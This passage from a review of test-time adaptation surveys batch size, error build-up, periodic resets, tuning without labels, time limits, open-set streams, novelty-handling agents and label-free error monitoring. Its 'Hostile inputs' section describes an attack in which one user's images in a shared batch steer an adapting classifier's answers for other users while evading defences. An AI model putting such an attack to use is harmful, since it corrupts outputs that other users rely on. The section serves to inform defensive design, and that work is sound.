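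Larger batches are not always practical. A clinic might wait days to collect 64 films, and the computer has to hold the whole batch in memory. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) tested batch sizes from 1 to 2,048, and Tent, CoTTA and SAR ran out of memory with large batches of satellite images. However, *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) found that accuracy rose with batch size when each batch mixed several kinds of shift.

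Another option is a network whose normalisation layers treat each image separately. Niu and colleagues found such networks more stable with small batches, mixed shifts and uneven classes, although one of them, the ResNet-50, collapsed under severe noise. It is also possible to select the images used for each update. *Ramen* (2026), a method for vision-language models, retrieves suitable earlier images from a memory, so the size of the incoming batch hardly affects it.

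### Errors that build up

After n updates, the parameters of CoTTA's slowly changing teacher are

θ_teacher = αⁿ θ_source + (1 − α) Σ αⁿ⁻ⁱ θ_student,i

where the sum runs over all the past versions of the student. With α = 0.999, the source model's share αⁿ is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.005% after 10,000. With α = 0.9999, it takes ten times as many updates to fall as far. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their errors, and it passes those errors on to the next student. CoTTA's random restoration of weights counteracts this only in part.

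To isolate the teacher's effect, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* used CoTTA's loss without its other safeguards. With a slowly changing teacher, accuracy was 27.3% on one pass through the ImageNet-C corruptions and 7.9% over 20 passes. With the teacher fixed as the source model, accuracy was 28.8% on one pass and 31.3% over 20. The student can still improve with a fixed teacher because it learns to give altered copies of an image the same label that the teacher gives.

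The researchers then put a fixed teacher into four complete methods and tested each on five long streams with two batch sizes. Accuracy fell clearly below the source model's in 21 of the 40 cases with the original teachers and in three with fixed ones. But a fixed teacher also limits how much a network can learn. On the stream where CoTTA had reached 52.8%, it reached only 35.4% with a fixed teacher.

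Accumulated changes can also cause forgetting, in which a network loses abilities it had before release. One measure is the share of images that the source model classified correctly but the adapted model gets wrong. This share kept rising in most of the experiments with the original teachers but stayed level with fixed teachers.

Forgetting can be mild, at least over short periods. In *Test-Time Training for Speech Enhancement*, Behera, Easow and colleagues (2025) adapted a network that removes noise from speech to 824 recordings from an unfamiliar collection, then retested it on the original kind of recording. Its score for perceived quality fell from 3.13 to 3.07 in the worst case. The unprocessed recordings scored 1.58. The score did not fall when they reset the network after each recording. Forgetting would matter to a hospital if an old scanner came back into service.

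### Resetting at fixed intervals

Press and colleagues suspected that earlier tests were too short to reveal these problems. They built a longer test, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which each run contains 7.5 million ImageNet images, ten times as many as the longest comparable test. Every image has two corruptions, one gradually fading as the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. They adjusted the severity so that a ResNet-50 without adaptation would stay at about 34%, 17% or 2% accuracy throughout a run, depending on the difficulty level.

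They also proposed RDumb, a deliberately simple method that restores the source model after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Between resets it uses ETA, which is EATA without the penalty that keeps parameters close to their original values. The table shows accuracy on CCC.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Renormalisation | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
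| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent and CoTTA ended up worse than no adaptation at every level. EATA did well here, but with a vision transformer on the medium level its accuracy was only 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted source model and 50.2% for RDumb.

Resets sacrifice little accuracy because ETA learns fast. On a new corruption, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images (200 batches) and then fell more slowly than it had risen, so a network reset every 1,000 batches spends most of its time near its best accuracy. On four corruptions set aside for choosing the interval, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Even with resets, adaptation made one of the study's nine networks less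 accurate. That network, another transformer, scored 8.0% on the hard level with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

Later methods have improved on this baseline, though not consistently. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) replaces the fixed schedule with a method called ASR. It measures how concentrated the network's predictions are on a few classes, and resets part of the network when this concentration rises above its running average. Because errors tend to damage the layers nearest the output first, ASR resets only those, and resets more of them when the rise is larger. A penalty also pulls important parameters back towards values learned earlier in the stream.

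The researchers added both kinds of reset to ROID, a method that keeps blending the adapted parameters with the source model's. They also tested two other recent methods, CMF and PeTTA.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with fixed resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |
| CMF | 49.3% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| PeTTA | 36.9% | 22.6% | 6.0% |

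ASR's advantage is large only on the hard level, and Lim and colleagues chose its settings on a held-out part of that level. But ASR also did better when they varied how long each corruption lasted. In that test, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy on the hard level from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* compared methods on five long streams. With batches of 64, RDumb had the highest average accuracy, at 53.3%. The best fixed-teacher method averaged 50.4%, and PeTTA, which was designed for long-term stability, averaged 46.6%. With batches of ten, RDumb's average fell to 46.2%, below the best fixed-teacher method's 48.8%. The comparison did not include ASR.

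### Choosing settings without labels

A method that learns needs a learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Developers normally choose it by measuring accuracy on labelled examples, which a hospital with no labels for its new films cannot do. A wrong choice can greatly reduce accuracy. When *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* multiplied the default learning rate by ten, CoTTA's accuracy on a long CIFAR-10-C stream fell from 56.0% to 10.3%, which is about chance. For AdaContrast, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, the same change raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.6%.

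Methods that reset after each image are less fragile but still depend on the learning rate. Huang and colleagues found that TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A was 52.7% at a rate of 0.01 and 47.4% at 0.05. If the best rate were the same across datasets and models, developers could find it on a labelled dataset before release. *Ramen* reports that its best rate is consistent across datasets and vision transformer sizes, but the best rate for many other methods varies.

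*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing settings for seven methods on five datasets. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C for four of the methods. Without adaptation, the network was right on 18.0% of images. MEMO adapts to one image at a time and then resets.

| How the researchers chose the settings | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
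|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for all test images | 31.4% | 36.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Lowest entropy | 1.5% | 2.0% | 33.3% | 22.6% |
| Highest accuracy on original data | 28.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Highest accuracy on another corrupted dataset | 31.1% | 14.6% | 31.8% | 23.9% |
| Labels for 100 test images | 30.3% | 32.3% | 31.8% | 23.6% |

Choosing the settings that gave the lowest entropy worked very badly for Tent and EATA, because a collapsed network makes very confident predictions. EATA was the best of the four methods when the researchers chose settings using all the test labels, but it fell behind AdaContrast when they used accuracy on the original data. A published ranking may therefore depend on labels that no user would have. Cygert and colleagues note that most papers list their final settings without explaining how they chose them, and that a 2023 benchmark used the test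 labels to choose its settings.

Settings that work on a short stream can also fail on a longer one. When the researchers repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, Tent reached 28.7% accuracy with settings chosen on another dataset and 60.4% with settings chosen using the test labels. Sometimes no setting is good enough. On DomainNet-126, a collection of photographs and drawings, Tent reached only 52.2% with the best settings, below the unadapted source model's 54.7%.

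Medical images pose the same difficulty. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers networks that outline structures in medical scans, reports that results are highly sensitive to the learning rate and the number of updates. The usual substitutes for labels are the entropy of the predictions and their agreement across altered copies of a scan. According to the paper, both fluctuate too much under a distribution shift to give stable results across medical centres.

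A few labels help a great deal in choosing an adaptation method's settings. Cygert and colleagues found that settings chosen with 100 labelled images usually gave accuracy within one percentage point of the best, though EATA lost almost four points on ImageNet-C. A radiologist could label 100 films from a new scanner fairly quickly, so a hospital has little reason to choose settings without labels. MEMO was the least sensitive to the choice of settings, since it never carries an error from one image to the next, but it was about ten times slower than the other methods.

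### Adaptation under time limits

Most tests deliver a new batch only when the method has finished with the last one, but a camera on a drone keeps producing images in the meantime. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested nine adaptation methods on ImageNet-C under several kinds of time limit. In the strictest version of one test, a batch of 64 images arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, roughly the time a ResNet-50 needed to classify it on their graphics card. The system skipped any batch it could not reach before the next one replaced it.

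| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy without a time limit | Batches answered | Correct answers as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% |
| Renormalisation | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 97.2% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 41.2% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 41.0% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 25.1% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 20.6% | 7.8% |

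CMF had the highest accuracy without a time limit, but with a limit it answered only a quarter of the batches. Even if all those answers had been correct, it would have scored 25.1%, less than renormalisation. Almost all the extra time went into learning steps after each answer.

Another test gave late answers partial credit. A third froze the model once adaptation had used a fixed total of extra computing time. When that total was one second, five of the six gradient-based methods fell to 0.1% accuracy after the freeze, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. They had replaced the training statistics in their normalisation layers with averages from too few batches. The sixth, SHOT-IM, had kept the original statistics and stayed at 32.2%. An operator who switches off adaptation may therefore also need to restore the source model.

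Without time limits, CMF was the best method on ten of the 15 corruptions and ETA was the best on none. Across 16 time limits and the same 15 corruptions, ETA came first in 103 of 240 comparisons and CMF in 29. CMF did worse than no adaptation in 79. The original ranking largely returned when batches arrived a quarter as often. The problem therefore matters for a drone but mostly not for a hospital with minutes between films. The main tests used default settings, shuffled images and one graphics card, and the winners changed on other hardware.

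### Hostile inputs

A model that learns from its inputs can be influenced by whoever supplies them. If an online service adapts one model on batches that mix several users' images, one user's images can change the answers others receive. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested this on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The attack made the model assign the attacker's chosen label to about 90% of the targeted images. The attacker needs a copy of the source model, but doesn't need to see other users' images or know which adaptation method the service uses.

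Earlier attacks either lowered overall accuracy or made the model predict one label unusually often, which an operator could notice by counting predictions. The newer attack keeps the overall mix of predictions close to normal, and Nguyen and Nguyen report that it also withstood existing defences.

Restoring the source model after each batch would not prevent this kind of attack, because the hostile images affect their targets within the same batch. A service could instead adapt a separate copy of the model for each customer, but this would help only if the attacker could not get images into the customer's own stream, and each copy would have smaller batches to learn from. The service could also use the fixed source model for inputs from people it has no reason to trust, which would remove this risk but give up the benefits of adaptation.

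## Meeting new classes and changed rules

Test-time adaptation normally assumes that every input belongs to a class the network already knows. But a hospital that adapts its X-ray network to a new scanner may also receive images from that scanner showing a disease the network doesn't know. Other systems face larger changes, such as new rules in a game that an agent is playing. The evidence is mixed on whether a system has to notice such a change before it can adapt, and the answer depends on what the system has to do after the change.

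### Streams that contain unknown classes

Suppose the network is unsure which of its three diagnoses fits a film of the unknown disease, so a detector would flag the film. If Tent then makes the network more confident, the film looks like a clear case of a familiar diagnosis. More confidence helps with a film of pneumonia if the top answer is right, but every available answer is wrong for the unknown disease, so the update only removes the uncertainty that would have led the detector to flag the film. The update can also affect other patients, because the network uses the scales and offsets that Tent changes for all films.

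Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, point to a second cause of harm, which is that unknown images distort the batch statistics used for renormalisation. Their method, UniEnt, tries to separate known from unknown images before each update:

1. A fixed copy of the source model computes each image's features and their cosine similarity to a typical feature vector for each known class. UniEnt keeps the highest similarity.
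2. UniEnt rescales these similarities to run from 0 to 1 within the batch and fits two bell curves to them.
3. It treats an image as known if the image more probably belongs to the curve with the higher average.
4. It updates the network to lower the loss

L = (average H of known images) − λ₁ (average H of unknown images) − λ₂ H(p̄)

Here H is the entropy and p̄ is the average prediction over the batch. The update makes the network more confident about images that seem known and less confident about the rest. The last term discourages collapse, in which p̄ concentrates on a few classes.

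Gao and colleagues made each batch half CIFAR photographs and half photographs of house numbers, with the same corruptions applied to both. Accuracy in the table covers only the known classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| Tent | 79.4% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 65.0% |
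| Tent with UniEnt | 84.3% | 92.3% | 59.1% | 89.3% |

UniEnt is less accurate than Tent alone when the test data contain no unknown classes. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) reports 83.8% accuracy for UniEnt on CIFAR-10-C without unknown classes, compared with 87.9% for Tent. A likely reason is that fitting two curves divides a batch even when all its images are from known classes, so the network learns to be unsure about some of them.

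Li and Shelhamer also tested each method's own filter on an equal mix of CIFAR-10-C and house numbers. UniEnt's filter rejected 77% of the house numbers, but it also rejected many photographs, and the network accepted and correctly classified only 68.5% of all the photographs. SAR's entropy threshold rejected just 9% of the house numbers. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) introduced this problem and proposed OSTTA, which skips an image if the network becomes less confident in its original label after adapting. OSTTA's filter did little better than chance, rejecting 53% of the house numbers.

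Better thresholds would not solve the problem. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* that even the best possible threshold on entropy or energy sorted only 76% of images correctly for CIFAR-10-C and 61% for a corrupted Tiny ImageNet. Each mistake makes the network more confident about an unknown disease or less confident about a known one such as pneumonia.

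Zhao and colleagues also found that lowering entropy lengthens the feature vectors of all images. Because the last layer stays fixed, longer vectors produce larger logits and higher confidence, even if the features match no class any better. Their method, ROSETTA, instead turns the feature vectors of images that seem to belong to known classes towards the average direction of their class, and shortens the vectors of images that seem unknown. With Tent on CIFAR-10-C, it reached 84.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 93.8%, slightly better than UniEnt. The two goals still conflicted, since without the shortening step accuracy was higher, at 85.7%, but AUROC was only 85.6%.

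Progress since then has been gradual. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) combines similarity to the known classes with a separate measure of uncertainty. The paper's score credits an image from a known class only if the model both accepts it and labels it correctly. The method beat the strongest earlier ones by an average of 2.1 points on the CIFAR tests and 1.3 on Tiny ImageNet.

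Replacing the softmax output layer with a sigmoid one can help, even without a filter. Softmax probabilities must add up to 100%, so at least one of the three diagnoses always gets a third or more. A sigmoid layer gives each diagnosis a separate probability, so all three can be low. When Li and Shelhamer made this change to Tent, its AUROC on house numbers rose from 70.0% to 83.0%, and its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

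Results on larger images were very different. Li and Shelhamer mixed ImageNet-C with equally corrupted photographs of similar classes that are not in ImageNet, and ran each method through all 15 corruptions without resetting it.

| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 43.5% |
| Tent | 5.6% | 42.7% |
| UniEnt | 35.5% | 50.1% |
| OSTTA | 38.3% | 43.0% |

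OSTTA more than doubled the network's accuracy although its AUROC was below chance. A network can therefore adapt to new conditions without being able to tell which images show unknown classes. Such a network would still give a patient with an unknown disease a familiar diagnosis. Most of the damage to Tent's accuracy had a cause other than unknown classes, because Tent reached only 9.6% even when the stream contained none. Results also depend on the network, as a vision transformer adapted with SAR reached 53.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 68.5% on the same mixture.

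The harm also depends on how many unknown images there are and what they look like. As their share of each ImageNet-C batch rose from 25% to 75%, UniEnt's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 32.4%, and SAR's accuracy on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation fell from 29.6% to 18.4%. Unknown images that resembled the known classes did less damage. OSTTA's accuracy was 40.6% without unknown images, 38.3% with images from similar classes and 35.2% with pictures of textures. This is mildly reassuring, because the unknown images that are hardest to detect seem to disturb adaptation least.

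### Learning new classes in sequence

A hospital would eventually want its network to diagnose the new disease as well as flag it. In class-incremental learning, a network learns groups of classes, called tasks, one after another, usually without keeping most of the earlier training data. It must then classify inputs from any of these tasks without being told which task each input comes from.

Suppose the X-ray network learns pneumonia and heart failure in its first task and tuberculosis and lung cancer in its second, and each film shows one disease. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split its prediction into two parts:

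P(class | x) = P(class | task, x) × P(task | x)

If the network assigns an 80% probability to a tuberculosis film belonging to the second task, and a 95% probability to tuberculosis among that task's diseases, its overall probability for tuberculosis is 76%. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so it is the sum of the task loss and the disease loss, 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27. In the theorem that follows, a "good" prediction is one with a low loss.

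OOD detectors can do the work of choosing the task. Each task has its own detector, which should accept the task's own classes and flag those of the other tasks. The detector for the second task should therefore flag pneumonia, although the network learned pneumonia long ago. Kim and colleagues prove that good prediction within tasks and good detection for each task are together sufficient and necessary for good class-incremental learning:

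- *Sufficient:* if the loss within the task is at most ε and the loss of each task's detector is at most δ_k, the total loss is at most ε + e^(δ_t) Σ_k (1 − e^(−δ_k)), where t is the input's true task.
- *Necessary:* if the total loss is at most η, there is a within-task predictor with a loss of at most η, and a detector for each task with a loss of at most η.

Suppose the within-task predictor and every detector give the right answer a probability of 90%, which is a loss of 0.105 each. With two tasks, the total loss is at most 0.33, so the correct class gets a probability of at least 72%. With ten tasks, the limit on the loss rises to 1.22 and the guaranteed probability falls to 30%. The detectors therefore have to improve as tasks are added to keep the guarantee from falling.

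The theorem shows that good detectors are necessary, but not that developers must build them separately. A detector for the second task can add up the probabilities that the network gives to tuberculosis and lung cancer. If tuberculosis alone gets 76%, the detector gives the task at least 76%. Any network that does well by this measure therefore already contains good detectors, even if its developers never built any.

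Low loss is also a stricter standard than high accuracy. A network that assigns a probability of 40% to the right disease and 20% to each of the other three has the right top answer but a loss of 0.92. The network's detectors could be poor without contradicting the theorem.

In experiments, better detection went with better accuracy. Kim and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and used HAT, a method that protects the parameters important to earlier tasks. The detectors had an average AUROC of 77.7%, and the network classified 41.1% of images correctly. They then trained each task with CSI, a detection method that uses rotated copies of images as examples of outliers. AUROC rose to 84.5% and accuracy to 63.3%. Accuracy within tasks also rose, from 84.0% to 92.0%, but that improvement alone would have raised overall accuracy to only about 45%, so most of the gain came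 from choosing the right task more often.

However, a high AUROC does not guarantee high accuracy. BiC, a method that stores some old images, had an AUROC of 87.9% but an accuracy of only 52.9%. This may be because AUROC tests each detector separately, while choosing a task requires comparing scores across detectors. Using a small number of stored images to put HAT's scores on a common scale raised its accuracy with CSI from 63.3% to 65.2%.

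None of this shows that a network can recognise a disease it has never seen. In *Open-World Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) call detection among the learned tasks "closed-world" and detection of anything else "open-world". Under their extension of the theorem, a system that must do both needs good open-world detection. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) draws the same distinction. Open-world detection is the harder problem, since Fang and colleagues showed that normal data alone cannot guarantee it. The theorem also describes a finished network and does not include a method for training one.

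The 2022 study suggests that a system could discover new classes and learn them without engineers. But the 2023 study argues that, without people, a system generally cannot obtain the names of new classes or check what its detector has flagged, and that detection errors carry over into learning. In the earlier example with 1% outliers, the detector flagged 535 films, of which only 40 showed the unknown disease. A network that learned all 535 as a new disease would be learning mostly from ordinary films.

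### Agents whose rules change

From 2019 to 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). DARPA wanted agents that could detect a sudden change in their world, characterise it (work out what had changed) and accommodate it (regain their performance). The agents had to do this quickly, with little new experience and no help from developers. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's methods and results.

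DARPA chose ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them. Researchers often test their own agents, which makes it hard to ensure that a test contains real surprises. SAIL-ON therefore separated the two groups, and the evaluators hid the changes, or "novelties", from the designers. The tests included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, the shooting game ViZDoom and balancing a pole on a cart, as well as recognising images and human activities. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three such domains and in a separate military one.

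Holder and colleagues illustrate the types with chess. The board might gain extra columns, a change in objects, or the opponent might adopt a new opening, a change in agents. Rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, a change in relations. A player might have to capture one piece of each type to win, a change in goals.

Each trial began with ordinary games or inputs, and the evaluators introduced one novelty at a point unknown to the agent. They ran the same trial with a baseline, a strong conventional agent that made no attempt to adapt.

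The evaluators scored detection and reaction separately. For detection, they counted the trials in which the agent reported a novelty after it appeared and not before, the trials with a false alarm, and how long correct reports took. For reaction, they used two ratios. Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 30% after it, and the agent wins 60% after it. The novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent after the change with the baseline before it:

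NRP = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

The performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two after the change:

PTI = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67

An NRP of 1 means the agent does as well after the change as the baseline did before it. A PTI of 0.5 means the agent does no better than the unadapted baseline. The evaluators also calculated both measures for the first 10% of games after the change, and PTI for the last 10%, to see how quickly an agent recovered.

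Neither formula includes the agent's own performance before the change. An agent that won 60% of its games both before and after the change, without noticing it or adjusting to it, would also score 0.75 and 0.67. The ratios therefore measure how well an agent performs after the change, whether or not it adapts.

### A Monopoly player and a smart home

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Monopoly agent that stores the rules as explicit statements. It predicts the state of the board after each move and compares the prediction with what happens. Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, normally $50, and ends up with $477 instead of $450. The agent tries every fine from $1 to $500, finds that only $23 fits, and updates the rule. It then plans by simulating a few moves ahead under the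 new rules and estimating the value of the positions it reaches.

An outside team tested the agent on more than 60 novelties in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The novelties changed the available actions, the interactions between players or the relations between properties. The table gives the results at the hardest of three levels. Both ratios are the agent's win rate divided by the baseline's 65%.

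| Novelty | Correctly detected | Ratio before the change | Ratio after the change (NRP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| Interactions | 100% | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| Relations | 80% | 1.50 | 1.45 |

The agent never raised a false alarm, but it missed some changed relations because a player discovers them only by making a particular move. For example, a new rule might force the owner of a colour group to build on all its properties at once, and an agent that never completes the group would not discover it. Yet the agent had its highest NRP for the novelties it detected least reliably. It had also beaten the baseline comfortably before any rule changed, so much of its NRP comes from strong play rather than adaptation.

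Adaptation still helped in Thai and colleagues' own tests, which compared the full agent with a version that could not detect, characterise or accommodate novelty. The full agent won 83% of games with changed actions, compared with 76% for the reduced version. It won 82% compared with 68% when relations changed, and 90% compared with 73% when interactions changed. Because the reduced version lacked all three abilities, the tests do not show how much each contributed.

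In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues tested OTACON, a smart-home agent that uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to recognise what a resident is doing, such as cooking or sleeping. Each trial covered 200 simulated days based on records from real homes, with a novelty starting between days 30 and 50. When OTACON detected a novelty that had lowered its accuracy, it retrained on the data collected since the change. The table shows results for four of the eight novelty types, each averaged over 90 trials.

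| Novelty | Correctly detected | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors | 17% | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Sensors in one room switched off | 17% | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| Data from a different resident | 90% | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Visitors in the home | 91% | 0.92 | 0.60 |

OTACON had a higher NRP when it missed switched-off sensors than when it noticed visitors, because the switched-off sensors did not reduce the baseline's performance and OTACON had no loss to repair. Multiplying NRP by (1 − PTI) / PTI gives the baseline's performance after the change as a share of its performance before. This share is about 60% for visitors and just over 100% for switched-off sensors.

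The researchers also tested a system that retrained every day whether or not anything had changed. It did about as well as OTACON, somewhat better on three types of novelty and worse on one. But it received correct labels from the first day, while OTACON received them only after reporting a novelty. Under OTACON's conditions, an agent that detected nothing would have had no labels to learn from. Both systems also received their accuracy so far after each prediction, which a hospital would often be unable to provide.

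### When adaptation needs detection

SAIL-ON's organisers, Holder and colleagues, also report that across the programme, how well agents reacted to a novelty did not directly depend on how accurately they detected it. Some agents coped without adapting because their approach did not rely on whatever had changed. Several teams had developed ways to characterise novelties, but this did not significantly help agents adapt. Since detection and adaptation compete for the same resources, the organisers advise designers to balance them.

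Holder and colleagues caution that nobody has found a reliable way to measure in advance how hard a novelty is, so an agent may do well on such tests because the change was easy. They add that hiding the novelties makes results difficult for other researchers to verify, though the organisers consider the secrecy essential.

These lessons are compatible with the theorem that good class-incremental learning requires good detection, because they concern a different task. In class-incremental learning, a tuberculosis film has one correct answer, and a network can give that answer a high probability only if it also gives a high probability to the task that answer belongs to. In Monopoly, many strategies can win, and some win under both the old rules and the new. For example, a player who never buys the green properties loses nothing when the rules for building on them change.

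"Detection" also has two meanings. The theorem's detectors assess every input, and they can be implicit in the network's probabilities. A SAIL-ON agent had to report once per trial that its world had changed. A smart-home system that retrains every day makes no such report, but it can still learn to tell a visitor's movements from the resident's.

Image streams with unknown classes combine both situations. OSTTA improved accuracy on known classes even though its AUROC for detecting unknown ones was below chance. Similarly, some SAIL-ON agents coped with changes they had failed to detect. But rejecting unknown images is a detection task, and adapting to a new scanner does not replace it.

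Detection also matters more when adaptation takes more effort. Holder and colleagues note that a game-playing agent gets feedback from its moves and can experiment to learn more, while an image classifier has to request labels. A hospital that receives a laboratory result for every patient could retrain its X-ray network each month without waiting for an alarm. If radiologists had to label the films instead, the hospital would need to decide when the work was worthwhile and which films to send them.

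## Checking and approving a model that keeps changing

Suppose tests before release show that the source model misreads 10% of X-ray films. Once Tent has adjusted the network's scales and offsets on a batch of new films, the hospital is using a slightly different model that nobody has tested, and after a thousand batches the difference may be large. The hospital could repeat the test after every update, but it would need a steady supply of labelled films from the new scanner, and with those it would have less need for test-time adaptation.

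Developers can estimate a changing model's error rate without labels, or limit its updates and test them before use. Rules for medical devices and other regulated products rely mainly on testing before use, although some let manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance.

### Tracking the error rate across updates

The risk monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas, described earlier, tracks the errors of a fixed model as labels arrive. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend it to a model that keeps changing and receives no labels. They track the average error rate of the models that the system has actually used:

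R̄_t = (1/t) [R_1(p_1) + R_2(p_2) + … + R_t(p_t)]

Here p_k is the model after k updates, and R_k(p_k) is its error rate on the kind of input that arrives at step k. The monitor raises an alarm when

lower bound on R̄_t > upper bound on R_0(p_0) + tolerance

where R_0(p_0) is the source model's error rate on data like its training data. The right-hand side stays the same throughout, so a network that became slightly worse with each update could still trigger the alarm, even if no single update did much harm.

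Without labels, the monitor has to estimate the left-hand side from the network's uncertainty, which is 1 minus its highest class probability:

1. Before release, run the source model on labelled calibration films from the first hospital. Choose the uncertainty threshold that best separates misread films from correctly read ones, and flag the films above it.
2. Record the share of calibration films that the threshold flags although the network read them correctly.
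3. After each update, run the adapted model on the same calibration films and choose a new threshold.
4. Flag each new film whose uncertainty is above the current threshold.
5. Take the average share of flagged films since release and subtract the share recorded in step 2.
6. Subtract a margin for chance. The result is the lower bound.

The threshold has to change because Tent raises the network's confidence in all its predictions. A fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer films, even if the network misclassified as many as before.

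The true error rate at any time is

(flagged) − (flagged but correct) + (misread but not flagged)

At the second hospital, the monitor can measure only the first of these shares. It uses the figure from the calibration films in place of the second and leaves out the third. The table shows two situations that the monitor cannot distinguish.

| Share of films | First hospital | Second hospital, case A | Second hospital, case B |
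|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| Flagged but correct | 5% | 7% | 15% |
| Misread but not flagged | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| True error rate | 10% | 24% | 16% |
| Monitor's estimate | 7% | 22% | 22% |

With a margin of three percentage points for chance, the lower bound at the second hospital is 19%. That is above the 17.5% limit from the earlier risk-tracking example, so the monitor raises an alarm in both cases. The alarm is correct in case A but false in case B, where the new scanner lowers the network's confidence on many films that it still reads correctly.

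The guarantee against false alarms therefore requires a limit on wrong flags, meaning flags on films that the network read correctly. Averaged over time, the share of new films with wrong flags must not exceed the same share among the calibration films plus the share of new films that the network misreads without a flag. Case A meets this condition, since 7% is less than 5% + 4%, but case B does not. The method of Amoukou and colleagues requires that wrong flags not become more common at all, a stricter condition that case A would also fail. The hospital cannot tell the two cases apart without labels.

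Even when the assumption holds, it protects only against false alarms. Like other monitors without labels, this one cannot detect a changed diagnostic criterion.

### How well the monitor worked

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, another method that learns from unlabelled inputs. They used 1,000 labelled calibration images, a tolerance of five percentage points and a total false-alarm probability of at most 20%. The monitor raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Under severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It also detected a harmful shift in school portraits taken later than the training data. On satellite images from later years, the error rate rose but stayed within the limit, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm.

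When the researchers gradually increased the noise, Tent kept the error rate under the limit for longer, but the rate still crossed it. The monitor's lower bound stayed close to one computed with the correct labels, so the lack of labels added little delay in detecting the violation. A simpler monitor, which treated the network's average uncertainty as its error rate, missed the violation in all but one case.

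Collapse is harder for the monitor to detect, because a collapsed network's own uncertainty may be meaningless. The researchers caused a collapse by running Tent with a very high learning rate, and the monitor detected the rise in errors soon afterwards. It probably succeeded because of the labelled calibration images. A collapsed network also gets most of those images wrong, so the threshold that best identifies its errors flags nearly everything.

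The monitor failed with methods that adapt only the network's last layer. These methods rescale the layer at every step, which makes the network about equally unsure of all its predictions, so uncertainty no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Using each image's distance from the nearest class prototype instead gave much better estimates. The energy score gave looser estimates than simple uncertainty. Schirmer and colleagues suggest this is because energy is better suited to separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones than correct predictions from errors. A hospital would therefore have to choose a monitor that works with its adaptation method before release, while it still has labelled data to test the two together.

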